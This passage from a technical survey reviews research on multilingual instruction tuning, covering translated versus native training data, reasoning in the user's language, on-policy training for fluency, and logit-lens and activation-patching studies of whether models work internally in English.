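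Later studies kept the kind of task fixed and replaced some English examples with examples in other languages. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. Llama 2 7B became much more helpful outside English after the first swap, and the improvement levelled off at three languages. Languages missing from the tuning data gained about as much as those included. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were rare or absent in pretraining, the answers were in the right language but mostly nonsense.

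This pattern fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. A few examples taught Llama 2 to reply in the user's language, and pretraining determined how good the reply was. The scoring exaggerates the improvement, though, because it gave the lowest mark to any answer in the wrong language. On more structured tasks, such as picking an answer out of a passage, the added languages made less difference.

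In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2, which was pretrained on hundreds of languages and already answered in the user's language after tuning on any single one. Replacing just 40 of 4,640 English examples with translations still improved its answers in other languages, including some with no examples in the tuning data, so replying in the right language can't explain the benefit. When the examples were split evenly among 12 languages, the model matched or beat models tuned on a single language in 8 of the 12, with a twelfth as many examples in each. But its English answers got worse as more English examples were replaced.

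That decline in English has two possible causes, because the size of the tuning set is

$$N = n_{\text{English}} + n_{\text{other}} ,$$

and an experimenter can choose only two of the three numbers freely. Substitution studies fix $N$, so every example in another language removes one in English. The languages may be interfering with each other, or the model may simply be getting less English practice. Even the levelling-off after three languages could hide a benefit from each new language that a loss of English examples cancels out. The alternative is to fix $n_{\text{English}}$ and let $N$ grow.

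### Adding languages to the English examples

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 220 training runs. They tuned each of five pretrained models (Qwen 3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B, and Gemma 3 at 1B and 4B) on 22 mixes of one to ten languages, and did this for two separate tasks. The languages in each mix supplied translations of the same examples, so adding a language added no new problems.

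For the mathematics task, the training data had 10,000 worked problems per language, and the test was 250 school arithmetic problems translated by people. The other task was to turn a user's request into an API call, a command to another program such as a calculator or a registration system. Each language had about 3,000 training examples, translated from English by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An answer counted as right only if the command and all its arguments matched exactly. The test covered English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, plus Telugu, which was in none of the training mixes.

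The table compares models tuned on English and one other language with models tuned on English alone. The gains are medians, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of times the bilingual model scored higher, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tested in | Gain, mathematics | Gain, API calls | Bilingual model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 8.4 | 9.27 | 35 of 40 |
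| Other non-English languages | 1.6 | 3.38 | 119 of 160 |
| English | 3.4 | 0.88 | 30 of 40 |

Examples in the tested language helped most. The gain in English is more surprising, since those models had the same English examples as before. It suggests that the losses in substitution studies came largely from removing English examples.

Adding more languages, up to ten, mostly improved scores further or left them unchanged. Scores in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu kept improving, while those in high-resource languages levelled off. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, whose scores on API calls fell slightly after four or five languages. This decline looks like a mild form of the curse of multilinguality.

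Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested whether a varied mix of languages could make up for leaving one out. They compared models tuned on several languages, but not the tested one, with bilingual models that had been tuned on it. For the two largest models, mixes of six or nine languages did not do significantly worse than bilingual tuning in Spanish and Japanese. The same was true of English, even in mathematics, where models tuned without English examples solved English problems about as well as those tuned with them. Leaving the language out hurt performance more for distant low-resource languages. Even models tuned on nine other languages matched the bilingual models in only 62.5% of cases and never beat them. Developers who want a model to work well in a language such as Swahili should therefore still include some examples in that language.

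### Whether the gains come from the languages

Part of the benefit may come from longer training. Each added language increased the total number of examples, and the models made up to six passes over the data in batches of 512. At these settings, an English-only model for API calls updated its parameters at most about 35 times, a bilingual model about 70 times and a ten-language model about 350 times. Dhaliwal and colleagues judged six passes enough for every run to converge, but 35 updates is very few, and an English-only run with twice as many would have been a useful comparison.

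For the API task, a model mainly needs to learn an exact format, and the names of commands and their parameters stay in English in every translation. More practice in any language could teach that format. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) similarly suggests that much apparent cross-lingual transfer may be a better fit to the test's format.

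To separate the number of languages from direct inclusion, Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted a regression to all the results. Leaving out the terms for model and task, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \dots + 0.089\, I + 0.053\,\sqrt{L/10},$$

where $I$ is 1 if the tested language was in the mix and $L$ is the number of languages. Including the tested language adds 8.9 points, while going from one language to ten adds about 3.6. But within each task, $L$ is proportional to the number of training examples, so the regression can't tell variety from volume either.

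The win counts are also weaker evidence than they look. Every mix had only one run per model and task, so four bilingual models share each English-only baseline. If a baseline scored low by chance, all four would look good against it. The 40 English comparisons use only ten English-only runs. The median gain in mathematics, 3.4 points, is eight or nine test problems.

Even so, the evidence supports keeping the English data and adding translations of it, at least for models with more than about a billion parameters. Whether linguistic variety itself causes the gains is less clear. All the added training data were translations, so the experiment did not test whether examples originally written in those languages would have worked better.

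### Reasoning in the user's language

Models now reply in the user's language more reliably when that language is widely used, but many write out their reasoning first, usually in English whatever the language of the question. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that reasoning in English can lose nuances of the question and prevents people who don't read English from checking the reasoning. Even the strongest open models they tested did not always reason in the user's language when asked to.

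Researchers trained a 3.35B-parameter model to reason in the language of the prompt. The training data combined a large set of English reasoning examples, translated reasoning examples in 44 other languages (fewer than 5,000 for most of them), and 4.9 million ordinary instruction examples in 67 languages, which contained no reasoning. The model then reasoned in the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which it had seen no reasoning examples. The ordinary instruction examples helped with those languages, but performance on difficult mathematics still depended on having many English reasoning examples.

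In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA for the Greek company Sophea AI. About half of their 118,000 examples contained reasoning in Greek. Translating reasoning tended to reduce it to a tidy summary, so they had commercial models solve most of the problems from scratch in Greek and kept only solutions that reached the known answer.

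Before tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning texts on Greek questions was in Greek, and most mixed English and Greek. After tuning, all four models reasoned in Greek on 97–98% of Greek questions, but accuracy did not improve. Three runs of one Alibaba model, Qwen3.6, with the same data and settings but different random seeds, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than nearly every measured effect of data or method. The model is larger than those of Dhaliwal and colleagues and was trained by a different method, but the result is a good reason to distrust gains of a few points from single runs.

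After tuning on Greek reasoning alone, the Qwen model still reasoned in Greek all 1,000 times it was told to reason in English about a Greek question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then trained models on matched pairs, with each problem and its reasoning in both Greek and English. These models reasoned in the language of the question by default, but they varied in how often they followed explicit instructions to switch. When told to reason in English, OpenAI's model did so on 62.5% of Greek questions, Qwen on 44.8%, and the two NVIDIA models on none. All four had the same training recipe, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

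### What reinforcement learning repairs

The tuned Qwen model also left out the requested final answer line on 24.1% of Greek questions, and in 3.5% of cases it put the answer in the section reserved for reasoning. Imitation may not correct such faults well, because a model trained only on good examples gets no signal about its own bad ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore used reinforcement learning, a form of on-policy training. A program scored the model's answers, so the method did not depend on a reward model that might score Greek text inaccurately.

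The researchers set their criteria for success in advance and compared several sets of rewards. The basic set rewarded correct answers, the requested format and finishing within a length limit. Another also rewarded following an instruction about which language to reason in. A control run used random rewards, because earlier research had found that even these can improve Qwen models. The table gives percentages of Greek questions.

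| | Before | Random rewards | Basic rewards | With reward for obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line missing | 24.1 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Answer leaks into reasoning | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasons in English when told to | 44.8 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| Reasons in Greek by default | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.3 |

The rewards nearly eliminated both faults. Random rewards had little effect, so the improvement must come from what the program was scoring. Instruction following improved by 9.1 points but fell short of the researchers' 60% target. The model kept reasoning in Greek even when it wasn't rewarded for doing so, whereas in earlier work on smaller models, rewarding accuracy alone had eliminated such consistency. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to about 77%, which is within the variation between random seeds.

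It is plausible that examples and rewards have different effects, because examples can teach a model a behaviour it never shows, such as reasoning in Greek, while rewards can only strengthen what it already does some of the time. The reinforcement runs covered only Qwen, with one run for each set of rewards, so it is unknown whether the same method could get the two NVIDIA models to comply at all.

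## Experiments that compare translated with native instruction data

Unlike Dhaliwal and colleagues, who added only translated examples, Chen and colleagues compared translated with native data. Their study was the first to do so systematically, and it covered Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The native examples came from the volunteers' Aya dataset, with 3,854 in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For the translated version, they took the same number of examples from the English part of Aya and translated them once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model from Cohere. They then tuned eight base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Gemma and five of Qwen 1.5), each time on one language and one version of the data.

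The researchers used both native and translated tests, nine in all, because translated tests alone might not show a difference between the two kinds of training data. Four were written originally in the language tested: questions that Russian speakers wrote about articles (TyDi QA), two collections of Chinese exam questions (CMMLU and C-Eval), and 50 open-ended questions in each language. The other five were translated from English: a machine translation of MMLU, a professional translation of MMLU, school mathematics problems (MGSM), questions that the model answers from a passage (XQuAD), and another 50 open-ended questions.

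The table shows average scores, calculated from the published results, for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and Qwen 1.5 7B and 14B.

| Test | Origin | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| TyDi QA | Russian | 33.3 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| XQuAD | English | 29.8 | 22.3 | 21.0 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | English | 49.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
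| MGSM | English | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.5 |

Models trained on native data scored higher on the Chinese and Russian tests and much higher on XQuAD, but native data made little difference on translated MMLU and none on mathematics. A developer who looked only at the last two results would conclude that translated data is good enough. Professionally translating MMLU didn't reveal the advantage of native data, since each model's scores on the two versions differed by at most 1.2 points.

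The results on open questions are harder to interpret. When GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to the translated questions, the four models averaged 3.9 out of 5 with native data and 2.8 with translated data, the largest difference in the study. Its grades on the native questions showed no advantage for native data. With Cohere's Command R+ as the judge, the advantage was slight at most on either set. This suggests that native test questions are not always better at revealing the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been trained on translated data, but they could not check this.

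They also found that on XQuAD and the open questions, native data had a larger advantage for models that scored higher. They expected this, because slightly worse training data can't do much to lower a score that is already low. But part of the correlation is automatic, because they compared each model's native-data score with the difference between that score and its translated-data score. A native-data score that is high by chance also makes the difference larger.

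### Missing knowledge or bad translation

Chen and colleagues used round-trip translation to separate the effect of translation defects from that of knowledge mismatch. They translated the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back. The resulting data has the defects of two translations but keeps the original subject matter.

On CMMLU, all five models scored higher when trained on the round-trip data than on data translated from English, with both translation systems. The researchers concluded that missing local knowledge probably hurts performance more than translation defects do.

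The published scores allow a rough estimate of each cost. Let $d$ be the points lost to one pass of translation and $c$ the points lost because the examples came from English. If the losses simply add up and each pass does equal damage, then

$$S_{\text{native}}-S_{\text{round trip}}=2d, \qquad S_{\text{native}}-S_{\text{translated}}=c+d .$$

For the same four models as in the table above, this gives:

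| Test and translation system | Native | Round trip | From English | One translation, $d$ | English content, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, Google | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| CMMLU, Command R | 58.0 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| TyDi QA, Google | 33.3 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| TyDi QA, Command R | 33.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

In three of the four rows, English content lowers performance at least twice as much as a pass of translation does. The exception is Russian with Command R, where the round-trip data did worse than data translated from English for three of the five models. With only 423 Russian examples and apparently one run per condition, the differences in that row may be mostly noise. The differences on CMMLU are also small, but all ten were in the same direction. That direction is more reliable than their size, given how much scores varied between random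 seeds for Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

The 4,000 examples probably taught the model little about China that it hadn't learned in pretraining. They may instead have given it practice using what it had already learned from Chinese text, which would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is also possible that Chinese and English volunteers wrote different kinds of requests, and that those from the Chinese volunteers happened to be closer to the tests. The round trip can't rule this out because it preserves the kind of request as well as the local knowledge.

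Evidence from models trained on image captions supports the idea that local content matters. *WAON* (2025) compares 10 million Japanese captions from the web with 10 million translated from English, filtered in the same way. Training on the native captions gave better results on tests of Japanese culture. The native captions also mentioned each Japanese concept in the tests 5 to 12 times as often, because the translated captions mostly described Western pictures.

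### Making translated data less harmful

Developers who have no native data can try to reduce the harm from training on translations. Chen and colleagues first cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, to a hundredth of its original value. The differences between native and translated data almost vanished on CMMLU and TyDi QA. But on XQuAD, Llama 2's score with native examples fell from 30.3 to 18.5, about the same as its score with translated ones. The models may have learned too little at that rate for the quality of the examples to matter.

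Tuning on eight languages together, with 241 examples in each, helped more on exam questions, bringing the translated versions within about a point of the native one on CMMLU. It did not narrow the gap on XQuAD, and for the largest model the gap widened, with scores of 45.6 using native data and 30.8 and 32.2 using translations.

Another option is to rewrite the translated requests with a language model. *The Art of Asking* (2025) does this to make them more natural, difficult and varied, and reports much better results than with plain translation, without using any native data. Rewriting could repair both defects that the round-trip experiment tries to separate, since it can change a request's topic as well as its wording.

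### Three Norwegian models with one ancestor

The tests that Chen and colleagues used mostly check whether an answer is right, rather than whether a native speaker would find it natural, where translationese would probably do the most harm. Samuel and colleagues studied naturalness in Norwegian by comparing three models derived from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model.

The first two start from NorMistral, a version of Mistral Nemo with further pretraining on Norwegian, followed by one pass over the 1,000 English examples of *LIMA*. From there they diverge:

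1. The on-policy model wrote its own answers to machine-translated requests from No Robots, a set of about 10,000 requests with answers written by people. An automated judge scored each answer.
2. The translated-tuning model learned to imitate machine translations of the No Robots answers. The translator was Tower-Plus, a 72-billion-parameter model that the researchers considered the best open one for Norwegian.
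3. The third model is Mistral's own multilingual assistant. It also served as the judge for the first model, so the first model can't have picked up its fluency from a more fluent judge.

Five native speakers then compared the models' answers to 100 requests. Each request had three pairs of answers, so each person read 300 pairs, which took 15 to 20 hours. They judged only whether the language was natural and grammatical, and ignored accuracy and completeness. For each pair, the model whose answer more annotators preferred got a point, and if there was a tie, each got half a point.

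| Share of points won (%) | Against on-policy | Against translated tuning | Against Mistral's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| Translated tuning | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Mistral's assistant | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

About a third of the comparisons between the first two models were ties, so the 67.5% means that the on-policy model won roughly half of the pairs and lost about one in six. Both models were far more fluent than Mistral's assistant, so in this experiment pretraining on Norwegian text mattered more than the post-training method.

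The remaining difference comes mostly from occasional traces of English. After one pass over the translated answers, the model began its description of the Eurovision Song Contest with *Basert på opprinnelsen* ("Based on its origin"). English sentences often open with a phrase of this kind, but it sounds odd in Norwegian. Later in training, the model wrote *på en natt i mai* ("on one night in May"), where the *på* is unnecessary in Norwegian.

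### How much the translator matters

A better translator might remove the problem, so Samuel and colleagues repeated the tuning with data from five translation systems. To avoid paying annotators for another round, they trained a model to score fluency from 0 to 100. Its scores matched the annotators' joint verdict in 85.5% of the cases where they had a preference, slightly more often than a single annotator's verdict did.

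| Translation system | Parameters (billions) | Fluency of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 | 82.4 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 | 68.2 |

The choice of translator changes the score by 17.5 points, but even with the best translator, the tuned model scores well below the on-policy model's 92.2. The scoring may be biased against OPUS. The scoring model learned to recognize disfluent Norwegian partly from sentences that other OPUS systems had translated into English and back, so it may be especially sensitive to patterns those systems produce.

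Small amounts of translated text also had an effect. In further runs, the researchers varied only the short stage before on-policy training. After on-policy training, the model scored 94.2 when the earlier stage was one pass over the 1,000 English examples, and 91.0 when it was one pass over a machine translation of them. On-policy training evidently did not undo the damage. Four passes over the English examples also lowered the score, to 92.8, so part of the loss may come from imitating fixed answers in general. The difference of about three points is weak evidence by itself because it appears to come from single runs, but it is consistent with the annotators' verdicts.

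### Why imitation changes a model's wording

The two training methods use the same kind of update but apply it to different text. For a request $x$, let $y^{*}$ be the translator's answer, and let $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(G)}$ be answers that the model has just written. Leaving out the adjustment for length and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the changes to the parameters $\theta$ are

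$$\Delta\theta_{\text{imitation}} \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x),$$

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{on-policy}} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(i)}\mid x).$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the parameters to make a text more likely. Imitation raises the probability of every word the translator chose, including any awkward ones. On-policy training raises the probability of one of the model's own answers if $\hat{A}_i$, the standardized score from the first section, is above zero, and lowers it if the score is below zero.

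Suppose the model writes four answers to *Beskriv Eurovision* ("Describe Eurovision"). The scores in this example are invented, and Samuel and colleagues used groups of eight answers. But they did instruct their judge to give an English reply at most 2 out of 10.

| Answer | Judge's score | $\hat{A}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, in Norwegian | 8 | +1.34 |
| Accurate but thin, in Norwegian | 6 | +0.45 |
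| Repetitive, in Norwegian | 4 | −0.45 |
| In English | 2 | −1.34 |

Training makes all the wording of the first answer more likely and the wording of the English answer less likely. None of the four contains the phrase "based on its origin", so this update gives the model no example of it to copy.

The difference in strength can be large. Say that at the start of an answer, the model would choose an opening $a$ with probability $p_a$. Models compute such probabilities from a raw score for each option. One step of imitation on a text that contains $a$ pushes its raw score up in proportion to

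$$1-p_a .$$

On-policy training pushes it, on average, in proportion to

$$p_a\,\bar{A}_a ,$$

where $\bar{A}_a$ is the average $\hat{A}$ of answers that begin with $a$. For an unnatural opening that the model would use once in 1,000 answers, imitation pushes with a strength of 0.999. Even if answers with that opening scored well, with $\bar{A}_a=1$, on-policy training would push with an average strength of only 0.001. Imitation is therefore good at teaching a model phrases it hardly ever uses, whether or not anyone wants it to learn them.

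The same formula explains why on-policy training may not remove an awkward phrase that translated examples have made common. The model will use the phrase in its own answers, and it becomes rarer only if answers containing it tend to score lower. If the judge overlooks awkward Norwegian, the phrase may stay as common as before.

### Judges that read better than they write

Samuel and colleagues trained the Norwegian model with eight judges and measured the fluency of each judge and of the model trained with it. Six of the judges are shown here.

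| Judge | Fluency of the judge | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

Across all eight, the correlation between the two is 0.067, practically zero. A judge that writes clumsy Norwegian can train a fluent model because the model learns only from the judge's scores, not from its Norwegian. If those scores also don't depend on style, natural and awkward wordings get high scores about equally often, and their effects on the model's wording mostly cancel out.

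The judges still had to understand Norwegian, and all eight answered at least 86% of questions correctly on a native Norwegian reading test. The experiment therefore doesn't cover judges that read the language badly, as they normally do in many low-resource languages.

No model in the study was trained to imitate answers written by Norwegians, so the researchers can't tell how much of the 67.5% comes from avoiding translation and how much from avoiding imitation. Imitating good native answers might produce a model just as fluent as the on-policy one.

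### Swedish loses idiom before grammar

Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, measured the same kind of loss in Swedish without asking the models to write anything. She gave each model pairs of sentences and recorded which sentence it assigned the higher probability. In one pair, one sentence used the Swedish idiom for comparing unlike things, *äpplen och päron* (apples and pears), and the other used the English idiom's apples and oranges. Other pairs contrasted a literal translation with what a Swede would say, or a correct sentence with one containing a grammatical error.

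The largest model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with further pretraining on Scandinavian text. Its developers had tuned it on an English dataset that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish. The table shows how often it preferred the better sentence.

| Type of pair | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish or translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 |
| Idioms | 94.1 | 88.9 |
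| Idioms with no English or German counterpart | 92.0 | 84.0 |
| Choice of word | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Other learner errors, mostly grammar and spelling | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The first row covers 134 pairs, so the model's correct answers fell from 110 to 80, and guessing would give 67. Its grammar scores barely changed. Two much smaller models, with 135 million parameters, fell to exactly 50% on the kind of pair in the first row. Kunz had translated their tuning data with a newer system instructed to write idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

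Most of the loss came early in tuning, which suggests that using fewer translated examples would not help much. The loss also fits the order in which the large model had learned Swedish. The model was near its final grammar score before the Scandinavian training began, but its preference for natural Swedish over translationese took longest to develop. She suggests mixing ordinary Swedish text into the tuning data but did not test this remedy.

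This study also had no native instruction data for comparison. Kunz points out that instruction data is formal and technical, while idioms are more common in speech. Training on native Swedish examples in the same style might therefore have caused some of the same loss, but it would have been less likely to make the model prefer English-sounding phrases.

### Basque speakers rate content and language

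The largest human evaluation of these methods covers Basque, which is unrelated to any other living language. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the starting model, whether training included about 3.5 billion tokens of ordinary Basque text, and whether the instruction data was in English, translated into Basque, or both. They generated the instruction data with Llama itself so that the models could not gain knowledge from a stronger one. Over two weeks, 1,680 Basque speakers wrote their own requests and recorded 12,890 preferences between pairs of answers, voting separately on content and language.

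The table compares models that were trained starting from Llama's instruction-tuned model. The ratings work as they do in chess, so only the differences between them matter, and their margins of error are roughly 10 to 15 points. The benchmark column shows the average score on nine Basque tests.

| | Content rating | Language rating | Benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama assistant | 766 | 783 | 50.8 |
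| Basque text and English instructions | 1,031 | 1,036 | 62.3 |
| Basque text and translated instructions | 1,045 | 1,034 | 61.5 |
| Basque text and both | 1,047 | 1,038 | 62.4 |

Ordinary Basque text made by far the biggest difference. Translated instructions did not noticeably lower the language rating, which seems to conflict with the Norwegian and Swedish results.

There are several possible reasons. Llama made many errors in Basque before adaptation, so it had little natural phrasing to lose. All three adapted versions also trained on Basque text alongside the instructions, much as Kunz proposes. All three learned by imitation, so the study has no equivalent of the on-policy Norwegian model. People voting on answers to their own questions may also notice plain mistakes more than slightly English phrasing, while the Norwegian annotators had instructions to look for such phrasing. Because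 this study had no native Basque instructions, it can't measure how much translation hurts the results either.

The ratings do support one conclusion from the comparison in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Basque test scores generally predicted the ratings well, and the best predictors included tests that people had written in Basque.

### Fluency and helpfulness

A developer choosing between these methods will care about more than fluency. The Norwegian annotators ignored whether an answer was true, so the 67.5% could in principle belong to a model that writes fluently but gets more facts wrong. Samuel and colleagues measured other abilities with automated judges and found that the choice of judge seemed to affect aspects of answer quality other than fluency. After 25 steps of on-policy training, their model wrote about Eurovision in good Norwegian but gave little information, and its answers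 became informative only after more training.

Translated text can also help with some tasks. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes four models with identical designs, two pretrained on native Norwegian text and two on translations from English. Throughout training, the native-text models did better on Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The translated-text models eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and elementary science. The tests' English origin may have favoured these models, or the English source text may have covered more of the science.

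The Basque study is one of the few to check safety. Sainz and colleagues compared two models trained on the same Basque text and English instructions. The one built on Llama's finished assistant gave unsafe answers to 24% of harmful Basque requests, compared with 44% for the one built on the untuned base model. In English the figures were 16% and 20%. Some safety training carried over into Basque, even though the instruction data was not designed to teach safety. The original 8B assistant gave unsafe answers to only 8% of the Basque requests, but mainly because it understood Basque too poorly to give a coherent reply. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests the test used only 25 harmful requests, so differences of one or two answers mean little.

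When a farmer asks how to store maize safely, correct steps and the right pesticide matter much more than elegant wording. Translationese matters more in letters, schoolwork and news, where people judge or reuse the writing itself. None of these experiments tests whether unnatural wording makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Languages with weaker models and translators

The clearest evidence of lost fluency comes from Norwegian and Swedish, both close relatives of English with good language technology. Both languages meet the three requirements of the on-policy recipe: a base model that already writes well, a judge that reads the language, and understandable translations of the requests. Kunz had about 25 billion tokens of Swedish web text for her own models, more than eight times the Swahili total in the three web collections mentioned earlier.

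The first requirement can fail even within the Nordic countries. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) studies a 1.3-billion-parameter Nordic model that often puts Icelandic words in the wrong grammatical case. Reweighting a model's own sentences does not help if most of them contain the error. The researchers used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to score several continuations of the same text, then trained the model on pairs whose scores clearly differed. Native speakers preferred the result in 80% of Icelandic comparisons, excluding ties.

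Two methods that sampled and scored new text at every step did worse with the same parser. One raised the share of Icelandic continuations that the parser accepted from 70.4% to 82.7%, while the share that an independent parser accepted fell from 75.8% to 71.8%. Training had fitted the model to one parser without improving its Icelandic. The other method showed the same pattern, but the independent parser's acceptance rate fell by only one point, which is too little to mean much. The Norwegian judge scored whole answers and did not reward grammar directly, which may have protected that model from the same problem.

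Translated examples are also likely to be worse in languages with less text. For *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024), researchers translated instructions into languages including Võro, from southern Estonia, and Livonian, from Latvia. They discarded examples in which the output was nearly identical to the input. Evaluators rated 20 translations for fluency and consistency, and checked whether each was still a valid instruction. The paper calls machine translation feasible in some cases but "far from ideal". Developers may still have no better option. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that native Wolof text is so scarce that the instruction data had to combine native bilingual material with Google Translate output.

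Worse translations make imitation more harmful, but weaker base models and judges make on-policy training less effective. The Norwegian result could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a language like Wolof.

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from Tibetan. It starts with a model tuned on 5,000 Tibetan-Chinese sentence pairs, then trains it further with reinforcement learning that rewards output with the right meaning. The score on a standard measure of overlap with human translations rose from 0.395 to 0.452. But the second stage used about 90,000 additional samples, so the improvement may come from the extra data as much as from the method. The tasks, translation and headline writing, are also much narrower than answering questions.

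Comparing native and translated instructions in a language with little text would be more informative, and the data already exists for at least one such language, Malagasy. Aya has nearly four times as many native pairs in Malagasy as Chen and colleagues had for Chinese.

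## Measurements of model internals and of generated text

A model's Norwegian or Swedish can sound English because the model was trained on translated examples, but it may also be because the model works in English internally. A model that learned mostly from English text might convert a Swahili question into English, work out the answer and then translate it back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a news report that a chatbot "thinks in English" and switches to Estonian at the last moment. The paper reports that many people assumed something similar without testing it.

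The claim can mean several things, so it helps to separate three hypotheses:

1. English words: the model turns the question into English, solves it and translates the answer back.
2. Shared concepts: the model has one representation of a flower for all languages, but it lies nearer to the English word than to the Swahili or Chinese one.
3. Separate processing: the model handles each language in its own way from beginning to end.

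The difference matters for safety because a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English should also refuse them in Swahili if the two languages share concepts and the model connects the Swahili request with the right ones. If the model processes the languages separately, there is no particular reason to expect its refusals to carry over.

### Decoding the middle layers into words

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it:

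$$h^{(j)} = h^{(j-1)} + f_j .$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the vector after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is what that layer computes from the current token and the earlier ones. In Llama 2 70B, the vector has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers. After the last layer, the model compares it with a stored vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token:

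$$P(t)=\frac{e^{\,u_t\cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s\cdot h}} .$$

The vector has the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply this final step early and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced this method, the "logit lens", in 2020.

Wendler and colleagues read out the word that Llama 2 predicted at each layer. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* without one. The middle layers predicted "flower", although the prompt contained no English, and the last layer correctly predicted 花. The team repeated this with 139 Chinese words and smaller sets in German, French and Russian, and also had the model fill in a missing word or repeat a word.

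When the 70B model translated into Chinese, the lens gave almost every token a similar probability in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70, it gave the English version of the right word a higher probability than the Chinese version. The Chinese word became the more probable of the two only in the last ten layers.

Shared concepts would also produce this pattern, which looks like translation from English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector has two components, one for the concept of a flower and one for language. The token "flower" is (0.9, −0.4) and 花 is (0.6, 0.8). In a middle layer, the model's vector is (10, 0), which encodes only the concept. The two tokens score 9 and 6, so the lens makes "flower" $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as 花. Later layers add 5 to the language component, which changes the scores to 7 and 10 and makes 花 about 20 times as likely as "flower". The English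 word appears in the middle layer and then disappears, even though the vector never contained anything specifically English.

Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the vectors align with the vocabulary to see which account fits better, using a scale where a typical token would score 100%. The score stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. Most of what the vector holds in the middle layers therefore has little to do with choosing the next word, in English or any other language. They concluded that the model works with concepts biased towards English, and attributed the bias to Llama 2's mostly English training text.

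How words are split into tokens also seems to matter. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, and when the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word became likely as early as the English one. In the other languages, where many words took several tokens, the English word became likely first even in this task.

### Swapping internal states

The lens shows what a researcher can read from a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. To test what the model uses, researchers change its internal state and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy a vector from one run into the other.

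In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the swap | What the second run then produced |
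|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the swap |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

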